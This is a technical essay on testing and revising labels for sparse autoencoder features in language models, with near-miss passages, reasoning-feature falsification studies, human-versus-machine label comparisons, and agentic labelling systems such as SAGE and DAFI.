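If one feature fires on "stop" after a negation and another fires on "stop" everywhere else, they will rarely fire in the same passage. Their Jaccard similarity will be close to zero, so the search will probably skip the neighbour that would best show that the label leaves out the negation. Comparing the features' directions, as EleutherAI did, may work better here because it doesn't require them to fire together.

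Discrimination scoring also can't test a boundary unless some other feature fires on text outside it. In the "Tom" example, if every "Tom" in the dataset followed "Hello", there would be no suitable pair, whatever features the SAE has.

### Supposed reasoning features

A wrong label can sound plausible because the words or structure that trigger a feature usually appear with the meaning the label describes. Researchers looking for reasoning features often compare a feature's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on ordinary text. If the feature is much more active on the solutions, they call it a reasoning feature. But step-by-step solutions also contain many phrases such as "Wait" and "Let's", so the comparison can't show whether the feature responds to the reasoning or to the wording.

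Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text.

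Some insertions were single words, and others were phrases of two or three words. A third method inserted a word together with the words that often preceded it. This method matters for structural constraints because the "stop" feature would respond to "don't stop" but not to "stop" alone.

The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations with and without the insertions, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Depending on the setting, between 45% and 90% of the features showed at least a small, statistically significant increase (d of 0.2 or more). The upper end of that range can give too strong an impression because it includes small effects. Large effects (0.8 or more) account for between 23% and 66% of features in the 14 settings with Gemma 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also classified each feature by its strongest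 effect from any insertion method, which makes finding an effect more likely.

Inserting words shows that they are enough to raise a feature's activation. It doesn't show that the feature ignores reasoning, since it might respond to both. The next test examined the features that had not responded to the insertions, up to 20 in each of the 14 settings. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detected and then wrote passages of two kinds:

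- ordinary text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, which counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning text;
- paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning text with the same logic in different words, which counted against the feature if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The model could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds. It stopped early once it had three successful passages of each kind.

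None of the 248 features met the study's definition of a reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. For example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay" activated a feature. In another case, a feature did not activate on an argument about a rational number. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". An accurate label for such a feature would name the phrase rather than "reasoning", which describes what text containing the phrase usually does.

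The paper gives a mathematical reason why SAEs might capture wording more readily than reasoning. Suppose reasoning text produces an activation with two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", with size *a* in a single direction. The other is the varied content of the reasoning, with a typical total size of *b* spread evenly over *n* directions. If the directions are at right angles, a common sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

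If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *n* is 100, a typical content coordinate is 1/√100, or 0.1. Setting λ/2 to 0.3 reduces the cue to 0.7 and removes almost all the content, even though the two parts began at about the same size. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected surviving content shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. They model an ideal SAE rather than real training, and present the model as motivation for the experiments.

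None of the 248 features passed, but the search was designed to find counterexamples, so this result doesn't measure how often the features fail on ordinary text. The definition is also strict, and many features with otherwise good labels might fail at some point in ten rounds of deliberate attack. The result would be more informative with a count of how many features with undisputed labels survive the same search. The researchers limit their claim to single features chosen by this kind of comparison and do not rule out reasoning spread across many features. The version published at ICML 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, keeps the main figures and the same limit on the claim.

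The paraphrases are the most useful part for labelling. They keep the meaning the label describes but change the form, so they can help show whether a feature responds to meaning or to form when both explanations fit nearly all natural text equally well.

### A short protocol

The best near misses change one element of an activating passage at a time. If "don't stop now" activates a feature and "the bus stop was empty" doesn't, the difference could come from the negation, the grammar or the topic. "Please stop now" leaves fewer explanations. For the "stop" feature, a first set might look like this, with the prediction of each label in the last two columns:

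| Passage | Element changed | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop now" | none | fires | fires |
| "please stop now" | negation removed | fires | silent |
| "can't stop now" | different negation | fires | silent |
| "don't halt now" | different trigger word | silent | silent |
| "don't ever stop" | word added between them | fires | unclear |

"Don't halt now" can't show which of the two labels is more accurate, but it tests whether both are wrong because the feature responds to meaning rather than the exact words. The last passage shows that even the supposedly exact label is ambiguous about whether "don't" must come directly before "stop".

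Simple edits like these are safer than asking a model to write text that almost fits a label, because EleutherAI found in 2024 that models do this inconsistently. EleutherAI suggested two edits that a program could make automatically: replacing the trigger with a synonym, and having a language model fill in new words around it.

The next step is to run each passage through the model that contains the feature and record the activation at the trigger token. A scorer's guess can't replace this measurement, because it shows how the scorer understands the label. The strength of the activation matters as well as whether the feature fires, since removing a negation might weaken the activation without eliminating it. Each edit also needs several passages. If a feature fired on 30% of uses of "stop" without a negation, a test with three such passages would detect no firing about 34% of the time, compared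 with about 3% for a test with ten.

Some near misses should stay hidden from the explainer until the label is final. An explainer given "please stop now" can add "except after 'please'" to its label and pass the test without finding the rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws its labelling and testing passages from separate articles, and each of its two language models tests labels written by the other. The hidden near misses should also include kinds of edit that the explainer was not shown, so that memorising exceptions is not enough to pass.

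If a scorer grades the label on these passages, the test needs a control with the wrong label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found a shortcut in stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. A rule that ignored the label got a higher score than language models that had read it, just by checking whether the middle token was marked. On passages without that shortcut, one scorer's simulation score was 0.331 with the real label and 0.013 with a label from another feature. Near misses can also create shortcuts, for example if every activating passage comes from the web and every near miss comes from a language model. If a label from another feature scores nearly as well on the same passages, the scorer is probably responding to a difference in style.

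## Comparing machine labels with human labels

Near misses can show that a label is wrong, but not whether anyone could have written a better one. One way to find out is to have a person label the same feature. Researchers have made this comparison since 2023, but with different people, evidence and scores each time, so the apparent reversal in their results isn't a single trend. People beat GPT-4 in 2023, did about as well as Llama in 2024, and scored far below machine labels in late 2025.

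### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

Bills and colleagues wrote some early labels for GPT-2 neurons themselves, then hired contractors to write labels as a human baseline and to evaluate labels. According to OpenAI's summary, even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Larger models were better at predicting a neuron's activity from its label but still fell short of people in human evaluations, according to a Bau Lab course page on the paper. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

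In July 2024, an EleutherAI researcher labeled 35 features from a GPT-2 SAE, while language models labeled 350. Llama 3 70B scored the labels by detection and fuzzing, and EleutherAI concluded that the human and machine labels were similar. With a tenth as many features, the human average would be about 3.2 times as uncertain as the machine average, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. EleutherAI also warned that people don't always write labels to score well on these tests, and that a different measure may be needed for the labels people find good.

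*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) followed with a larger comparison, on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The machine labels came from an explainer, a version of GPT-4o mini trained on high-scoring labels, which wrote 25 drafts per neuron. For the human labels, four experts each labeled several neurons, and the one whose labels consistently scored highest, a coauthor of the paper, then labeled 100 more. This person worked from the same strongly activating passages as the explainer, without seeing the machine labels. They could check a draft's simulation score and revise it, averaging three drafts and 3.6 minutes per neuron. For both human and machine labels, the researchers picked the draft that scored best on one set of passages and tested it on another.

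The machine labels averaged 0.61 and the human labels 0.55, with the machine label scoring higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The scorer may have been biased toward the machine labels, because it was trained on labels from a similar explainer. When an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine label scored higher on 65 neurons. The machine average was still about 12% higher than the human average, so the scorer's training probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

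The number of drafts may matter more. Choi and colleagues show five machine drafts for one neuron. Only one, a list of fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", identified the letter pattern, and it scored 0.86. The other four, which included "specific terms related to technical information", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. If each draft has a one-in-five chance of finding such a pattern, a one-shot label misses it 80% of the time. Three independent drafts would all miss it 51% of the time, and 25 would all miss it only 0.4% of the time. A person's revisions aren't independent draws, but the example shows how choosing among many drafts can catch a structural constraint that a single draft usually misses.

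The evaluation did not rigorously test whether the machine or human labels captured structural constraints. For each neuron, it used the 20 passages from a fresh set of text that activated the neuron most strongly and five passages chosen at random, but included no deliberate near misses.

### The 27-feature comparison

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three labels for each of 27 features from the SAE used in their 50-feature audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two of them, a one-shot label through Delphi and another as an agent that first ran experiments on the feature. Human interpretability researchers wrote the third to meet the audit's five criteria. They used Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the scoring.

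| Measure | People | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The write-up's summary compares people's detection score (58%) with the averages of all three scores for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%). When both are scored on the three-score average, people trailed Delphi by about 16 points. They trailed by 27 points on detection alone and by less than two on embedding.

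Bad luck in the choice of features probably doesn't explain the human result. If each author had an equal chance of winning each feature, people would win at most one of the 27 about once in 4,000 trials. It is still unclear whether the scores measure the quality of the labels.

### Three human labels that scored badly

Feature 1 gives the clearest evidence of a scoring problem. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which adds "thus far" and "to date" and names the trigger word in each phrase, scored 59%.

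If the test was balanced, a score of 97.5% with Delphi's label means that the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating passages, even if it rejected every silent one. Any passage that contains "so far" also fits the human label, so a scorer that applied both labels literally to the same passages would accept at least 95% of the activating passages with the human label too. It could then score 59% only by accepting at least 77% of the silent passages. Random text doesn't contain "thus far" or "to date" nearly that often.

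The human label therefore can't have scored 59% just because it was too broad. If the scorer rejected all the silent passages, it must have recognised only 18% of the activating ones. It may have had trouble applying a label about individual words to unmarked passages, or applying one with longer wording. In either case, the score mostly reflects a failure to apply the label. The extra phrases also could have added little to Delphi's score on this test, because even a perfect label would have beaten it by only 2.5 points.

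Feature 11 is an output feature. The human label described the feature as anticipating a next token related to applications, and it scored 55% on detection. Delphi's label described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%. To use a label like the human one, the scorer has to predict whether another model was about to promote a certain kind of word, which is much harder than checking whether the word is present. EleutherAI pointed out this difficulty in 2024 with the Pythia feature that promotes "her" and "she".

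Detection is therefore the wrong test for this human label. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already distinguished the claim that a neuron fires on text about a concept from the claim that it plays a causal part in how the model uses that concept. Testing the second claim requires changing the neuron's activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider input labels wrong for output features, but the 85.5% result suggests that Delphi's label was a useful guide to when feature 11 fires. The two labels describe different aspects of the feature, and a complete label would probably include both.

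Feature 7 is the hardest to explain. Its human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate in manual testing. On a balanced test, random guessing would score about 50%, and a detection score of 30.5% means that the scorer accepted non-activating passages more often than activating ones, by 39 percentage points.

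The activating passages may have looked ordinary to the scorer, while the random passages contained more odd grammar. Alternatively, the label may have been wrong about most of the feature's activations. The manual testing doesn't rule this out, especially if the researchers wrote test sentences to fit the label, because a label that covers only part of a feature's range can pass such a test.

### Explaining the gap

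Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human labels are better by their criteria and that the scorer penalises the qualifications in those labels. In their view, people who look beyond the strongest examples find noisier activations and write labels that are more accurate but harder to apply. If so, a better scorer, or a person applying the labels, should close much of the gap. The near tie on the embedding score is consistent with this, because that score doesn't require a model to follow the label's conditions. But embeddings mostly reflect topic, so a human label with the right topic and the wrong structural constraint could also score well.

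The label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text", a label for a different feature, scored only 39% and 68%. Both labels are short and contain no qualifications, so something else must explain the second label's low scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine labels and was also the scorer, so it may also have been better at applying labels in its own style. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the human author could use the scores to revise the labels, and the gap was much smaller. This suggests that the author's aim matters, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

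The simplest alternative explanation is that some human labels are wrong. If so, they would still score badly with a different scorer, or when people applied them to new passages. This explanation is plausible for feature 7 but poor for feature 1, where the human label includes everything in Delphi's label.

Some features may also have no clean description. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that this limits the scores and that all three authors come close to the limit on difficult features. They grouped the features by the share of their total activation that falls on the single most common token. The table gives averages of the three scores, and its last column averages the best result for each feature.

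| Activation on the most common token | Features | People | Agent | Delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best scores fall as activation spreads over more tokens, which fits the idea that some features are harder to describe. But a limit on how well a feature can be described can't explain why two labels for that feature score so differently. Human labels scored 19.5 points below Delphi's even in the first group, whose features should be the easiest to describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse, but the gap between human labels and Delphi's was 17.0, 10.6 and 16.7 points in the other three groups. With only five features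 in most groups, these figures don't establish a trend either way.

They treat the low human scores as weak evidence for a ceiling. That inference seems mistaken, because people scored well below both machine methods. Better evidence would be several good labels for the same feature that all score about the same, including when people apply them. The similarity between the agent and Delphi is somewhat more relevant, but the two methods share a model and a scorer.

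The scorer seems to have misapplied the label for feature 1, the test seems to have been the wrong kind for feature 11, and the label itself could be bad for feature 7. The 27-point gap on detection therefore doesn't measure how much worse people are at labeling features. It also doesn't show that the human labels are better, because Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by criteria that the human labelers had set out to meet.

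### What human labels leave out

Human labels can omit structural constraints too. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues asked people to describe features and neurons in Pythia-70M and rate their interpretability. The annotators came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each feature or neuron, they saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, example passages, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was turned off.

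A common error among the human annotators was to label the topic, for example "text about politics", and miss grammatical context such as "plural nouns". Marks and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this and suggest testing other versions. They don't report how often it happened, but the annotators made this error despite having some relevant expertise, and one-shot machine labels miss the same kind of context.

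A separate set of labels from the same project has the reverse problem. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann reanalyzed 722 human labels for features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Only 235 of the labels were distinct, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was applied to 101 features.

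McCann also measures how much a label tells a reader about which feature it belongs to. If *N* is the number of features and *nₐ* is the number with label *a*, the information in the labels is

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) · log₂ nₐ

The first term is the information needed to identify one of the 722 features, which is 9.50 bits. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader knows the label. It is 2.85 bits, about the same as a choice among seven equally likely features. For the label "plural nouns" alone, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits.

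The 82.1% isn't a general rate of label sharing, because the researchers didn't choose the features at random. They were looking for circuits, which are sets of features that work together to produce a particular behavior. For the main Pythia circuits, the behavior was matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They then estimated how much each feature affected the model's preference for one verb form over the other:

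m = log P("are") − log P("is")

effect of feature *f* = m(with *f* set to its value in the other sentence) − m(original sentence)

A feature entered the circuit only if its effect was large enough. This selects for features that carry information about grammatical number, so "plural nouns" is unlikely to be a rare label. The Gemma features probably have a similar bias, since McCann attributes their higher rate of sharing largely to many features being in the same conceptual area.

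The published corpus sizes don't add up either. McCann gives 470 labels for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, which would leave 746 after removing one duplicate, not 722. The missing 24 make little difference to the main result. Depending on their labels, the share of features with a shared label could be from about 79% to 86%.

The 101 "plural nouns" features come from two models and several layers, and some may do nearly the same job in different places, so the shared label alone doesn't prove that the label omits something. The researchers' notes are better evidence. They describe some of these features as active in algebra or scientific contexts, others in several languages, and one as "mainly in PPs, object position. not sure if spurious". PPs are prepositional phrases, so this last note describes a possible condition on grammatical role that the label leaves out.

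Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had qualifying words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except" in those notes, so a short label can omit something its author knows. Labels in this set average three words, and many are too short to include a second condition. What people omit may also depend partly on what they are looking for. In the earlier annotation task, people named the topic and missed the grammar. In this project, which was about grammar, they named the grammatical class and often left the context to a note.

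McCann expects machine labels to collide at least as often as human labels, because explainers see less evidence and work under tighter budgets, but he didn't measure this. An exact count of repeated labels could suggest the opposite, because it would miss any cases where Delphi gives two features differently worded labels with the same meaning. A fair comparison would have to match labels by meaning.

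Short human labels can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They read the evidence for all 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and turned those off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

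For comparison, turning off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, identified using labeled data, gave almost the same result, 88.5% for profession and 54.3% for gender. So human judgements were good enough for this task, but it only required telling gender features from profession features. A label that missed a neighboring word or a grammatical position could easily have led to the right decision.

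### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to give people and models the same evidence and tools. In the 27-feature comparison, people could test prompts and amplify features, while Delphi worked only from examples. The agent had tools much like those on Neuronpedia, so it is a closer match for people than Delphi is. A better design would have both people and models write one label from a fixed set of examples and another after using the tools. This would separate the effect of who writes the label from the effect of the evidence.

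The human labelers and the model also need the same number of drafts, the same length limit and the same goal. If people write for a reader and the model writes for a scorer, the result partly reflects that difference in goals. The comparison also depends on whether either side can see its scores while revising. If both can, the final test needs passages that neither has used.

The researchers should choose the features at random before anyone labels them, and analyze output features separately. The results from Choi and colleagues give a rough idea of how many are needed. With the ordinary Llama scorer, the average difference *d* was 0.04 over 100 neurons, with a p-value of 0.02. That implies that the difference varied between neurons with a standard deviation *s* of about 0.17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level, a study would need

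n = (2.8 · s / d)² ≈ 140

This evidence is only a guide, since it comes from neurons and simulation scores. Twenty-seven features were more than enough to detect a 27-point gap, but too few to reliably compare methods that differ by a few points.

At least two people should label each feature independently. Choi and colleagues chose the best-scoring of four annotators, so their result doesn't show how a typical expert would do. If two experts' labels differ from each other as much as from the machine's, we can learn little about people in general from the comparison. The model should also write several independent labels, since one label can leave out a pattern that another includes.

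Graders should predict whether the feature fires on each new passage, without knowing who wrote the label. Rating how well a label seems to fit is less informative, because a broad label can fit every activating passage. Some graders should be people, and at least one scoring model should have written none of the labels. This would help separate the explanations for the 27-feature result. If the scorer was the problem, the human labels should score much higher with human graders. If the human labels were wrong, their scores would stay low. If the features have no clean description, all the labels should score badly with every grader.

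Human grading can be affordable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdsourced judgements to compare ways of describing neurons in image models, and brought the cost down to $2,160. A method called Linear Explanations performed best overall, ahead of recent methods based on language models. Oikarinen (2026) acknowledges in a supplement to the paper that time and budget still limited the study to a few models and layers. Judging text features may also take longer than judging image features, especially when graders have to recognise a grammatical role.

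The test passages should include near misses, scored separately, because a label that omits a condition can still score well on easy random passages. The most useful passages are those on which the competing labels disagree. For feature 1, these would contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". Running a few dozen of them through Gemma and recording where the feature fires would show whether the human author was right to add those phrases, without relying on a scorer.

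## Revising a label by experiment

Researchers can use near misses and generated passages to improve a label as well as to grade it. They usually hand this work to an agent, a language model that can run experiments and act on the results. The agent works through a loop:

1. It proposes one or more labels from activating examples.
2. It writes passages that should activate the feature if a label is right, and others that should not.
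3. It runs the passages through the model that contains the feature and records the activations.
4. It keeps, changes or drops each label.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until new passages stop exposing errors or the budget runs out.

The third step matters most. A language model that simply reconsiders its label gains no new evidence about the feature.

### Testing "video" against recorded evidence

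Parkhamchuk and Payne describe one of these tests in their write-up of the SPAR agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. The feature responded to text about recorded evidence, and the agent had to find out whether the word "video" alone would activate it. The agent wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, so it ruled out the label "the word 'video'".

This doesn't yet establish that "recorded evidence" is a complete label, because the feature might need both the topic and the word. The invented passages below would help to separate the three possibilities:

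| Passage | "video" | Recorded evidence | "video" as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the band released a video" | fires | silent | silent |
| "police released a video" | fires | fires | fires |
| "police released an audio tape" | silent | fires | silent |

An agent that stopped after the music-video test could replace one overly broad label with another that is too broad in a different way. The third passage tests whether the feature depends on exact wording, a condition the topic label would omit.

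The SPAR agent uses four kinds of test. Positive tests should activate the feature, and negative tests, such as the music-video sentences, should not. Contrastive pairs differ only in the element being tested. Break tests are edge cases that the agent writes to prove its current label wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the tool for running these tests was the most useful one they built.

The agent can also sample weaker activations, list the tokens that a feature promotes, and steer the model by amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model writes. Steering worked best at strengths of about 2 to 3, and higher values produced gibberish. Two memory tools let the agent save findings during a run and retrieve them before writing the final label.

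### SAGE: several labels at once

SAGE, the system that Han and colleagues released in November 2025, tests several labels for a feature in parallel. GPT-5 proposes them from ten strongly activating passages, writes test text for each, and reads the resulting activations. It then makes one of four decisions about each label:

- Accept it, if the test text activates the feature strongly, as predicted.
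- Reject it, if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it, if the results fit only partly.
- "Refute" it, which despite the name means keeping the label and trying different text to find out why the prediction failed.

The last option makes sense when the test passage was badly written, but it also gives a wrong label another chance. When several labels survive, SAGE combines them, so the final label can cover a feature that responds to more than one pattern.

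Several of SAGE's published labels include conditions on the form of the text. Neuronpedia's label for one feature includes land-based habitats, animals and planets, while SAGE's label specifies the token "terrestrial" and its fragment "restrial". SAGE also found a weak response to "aquatic" when it appears in a list with "terrestrial", which is a condition on neighbouring words. Another label covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "hamster" and "Amsterdam". All five words contain the letters "mst", so someone reading only the activating words could easily write too broad a rule.

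### DAFI: separate feedback on each part

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the label into three parts. The input part describes the text that activates the feature, the output part describes the tokens that the feature promotes, and the functional part connects the two. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The paper's agent, DAFI, scores each part separately, so it can rewrite a bad output description without changing a good input description.

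For the input part, the agent writes some passages that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. If A is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature, and B is the share of outside passages that leave it silent, the Input score is

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A label that is too broad lowers A, while one that is too narrow lowers B, but only if the outside passages include a case the label wrongly excludes. For example, the label "'stop' after 'don't'" could wrongly exclude "won't stop".

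If the A part of the score is low, the agent narrows the label and writes new fitting passages. If the B part is low, the agent adds exclusions and writes harder outside passages. Exclusions such as "except after 'please'" can raise the score without stating the rule.

DAFI's most useful addition for structural constraints is short-context token probing. The agent inserts almost every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. For one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, none of 255,994 tokens activated it on their own. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". Both scans used the same tokens, so the difference must come from "Despite". Many of the reported tokens describe something good, so the feature may need both a particular preceding word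 and a certain kind of word after it. Testing whether "Although" works equally well would take another scan.

Probing saves computation only when researchers study a few features. On average, one feature needed about 0.59 million tokens of model input, compared with 4.72 million for a pass through Neuronpedia's text. For 100 features, probing used 86% more tokens than that pass. The agent requested scans beyond the initial one for only five of the 100, so most never had a vocabulary-wide test of a preceding word.

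DAFI also saves successful repairs and reuses them on later features. After it had worked on 120 features, 92% of a separate set of 50 features passed all three parts of the test, up from 58%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4.

### Gains in some studies, a near tie in another

The main results use different baselines and scores. The SAGE figures below are averages over four layers in each of three models, with ten features per layer. DAFI's baseline is its own first draft.

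| System | Explainer | Features | Score | Before or baseline | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 | Average of detection, fuzzing and embedding | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| SAGE | GPT-5 | 120 | Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| SAGE | GPT-5 | 120 | Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DAFI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 250 | Input score | 83.3% | 93.3% |

Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature to at least half its maximum activation in its ten strongest examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on existing text. Han and colleagues highlight a 458% gain in generative accuracy, but this comes from ten features in one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, where the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

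The choice of score probably explains much of the disagreement. In layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.28 to 0.56 but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.67. Both gains were measured with the same features and explainer, so the difference between them must come from the test. The SPAR agent, which worked on layer 20 of the same model, was scored mainly on existing text, so a generation test might have shown a larger benefit there too.

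Revision improves generation scores most, which makes sense because the loop repeatedly checks whether passages written from a label activate the feature, and the generation test measures the same thing. The test correctly penalizes one-shot labels that omit a condition. But like other generation tests, it can't detect a label that is too narrow, so SAGE's gain may come partly from labels that cover only a feature's strongest pattern.

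SAGE's gain in predictive accuracy may also depend on which features are being labeled. On Gemma, the gain was largest in layer 3, where the score rose from 0.68 to 0.83. There was no gain in layer 11 of Qwen3-4b. But gains don't consistently shrink in later layers, since GPT-OSS-20B improved from 0.52 to 0.68 in layer 23.

A stronger explainer could also help, but these comparisons don't test that, because Parkhamchuk and Payne used the same model for the agent and for Delphi, and Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both of their methods. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tested several explainers in a similar loop. A revised label ranked best for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

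In those comparisons, up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would win 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, but with GPT-4o mini the original won almost twice as often as the expected 20%. The win rates therefore don't show that revision helps, although they suggest that GPT-4o mini is worse at it than the other two models. Individual revisions can still be valuable. For example, one original label described expressions of knowledge about technology, and all four revisions added that the text was informal French.

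On the same 100 features, Liu and colleagues report Input scores of 91.4% for DAFI and 78.3% for SAGE. Most of the gap comes from passages just outside the label, where DAFI's accuracy was 91.2% and SAGE's was 72.8%. But DAFI's labels scored 82.1% before revision, so revision accounts for about nine of the 13 points. The comparison also favours DAFI because its agent used the Input score to revise labels, while SAGE's did not.

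Averaging over easy features can hide a gain on hard ones. Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026), in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, report 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret SAE features. Their agent also found a meaning for a feature that had puzzled them, which fires on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. These results are a plausible reason to revise the labels of hard features first, but the SPAR agent scored slightly below Delphi even on its five most diffuse features.

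To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run the systems on the same features with the same explainer and number of drafts, then score every label on both generated and existing text, including near misses.

### How revision goes wrong

The SPAR agent began well on feature 7, running five rounds of experiments to test four theories. It then rephrased the label 45 times in a row, trying to improve the score by 2%, without running another experiment.

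A search like this can raise a score without improving the label. If the scores of 45 equally good phrasings varied by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best would score, on average, about 2.2 points above the mean. Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result. It beat both the agent and Delphi. Better labels may explain part of its lead, but picking the highest of several noisy scores would raise the average anyway.

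The scorer also influenced the agent's design. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because the scorer gave that style higher scores. The researchers cite the 0.81 correlation between the two methods' scores as evidence of convergence. This is weak evidence, because both methods would tend to score well on easy features and badly on hard ones even if their labels had little in common.

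The agent rarely used steering for a similar reason. Parkhamchuk and Payne had added the tool to identify output features, but the agent's target was to improve detection and fuzzing scores, and a label about a feature's effects doesn't improve them.

In long runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, the agent also lost track of early findings and gave too much weight to recent ones. Sometimes it reached a correct label partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. It also kept refining bad ideas when it should have started again. Retrieving saved findings before writing the final label consistently helped, but did not solve all these problems.

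Liu and colleagues had to redesign a score for output descriptions because it was easy to game. The first version measured how many of the ten tokens that a feature promoted most were covered by the description. A vague description could cover all ten. The next version used 30 promoted tokens and subtracted points for covering tokens that the feature suppressed.

A label can still do well on their Input score while leaving out much of what activates the feature. For another layer 18 feature, Neuronpedia's activating examples consisted mostly of the English word "the". In token probing, "InThe" activated the feature most strongly, and "Nei", "Nella" and related words in several languages also activated it strongly. The agent's most specific label, for Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", received a perfect Input score, but as a description of the whole feature it would leave out the English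 examples and the strongest trigger.

### Held-out tests and stopping rules

The passages used to revise a label can't also be used for its final grade. DAFI runs for up to ten rounds and keeps the best version, but Liu and colleagues report the same scores that guide its choices. A label can pass such a test by luck. If its predictions are right for 70% of passages on each side of its boundary, it has a 28% chance of passing a test that requires at least four out of five correct on each side. If the same label is tested on fresh passages each time, its chance of passing at least once is 63% in three attempts and 96% in ten.

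It is safer to divide the passages into three sets before the agent starts. The agent uses one set to write labels and another to choose between versions, and researchers use the third, the test set, to grade the final label once. The test set should include both natural activating passages and near misses. If the grade prompts another revision, the revised label needs a new test set.

A failed search for counterexamples is a better reason to stop than a high score. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando require three things before their agent stops early: the best label stays the same, its rank hardly improves, and new negative passages reveal no further errors. How much the third condition means depends on the number of passages. If *n* near misses of one kind all leave the feature silent, the 95% upper limit on how often such passages activate it is

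u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 63% after three passages, 22% after 12 and about 10% after 30. Under SAGE's review instructions, two or three tests per label are enough. That many may catch a gross error but give little evidence about a condition that usually holds for the feature. The formula also assumes that the passages are a fair sample of their kind, so 30 variations on one sentence don't count as 30 tests.

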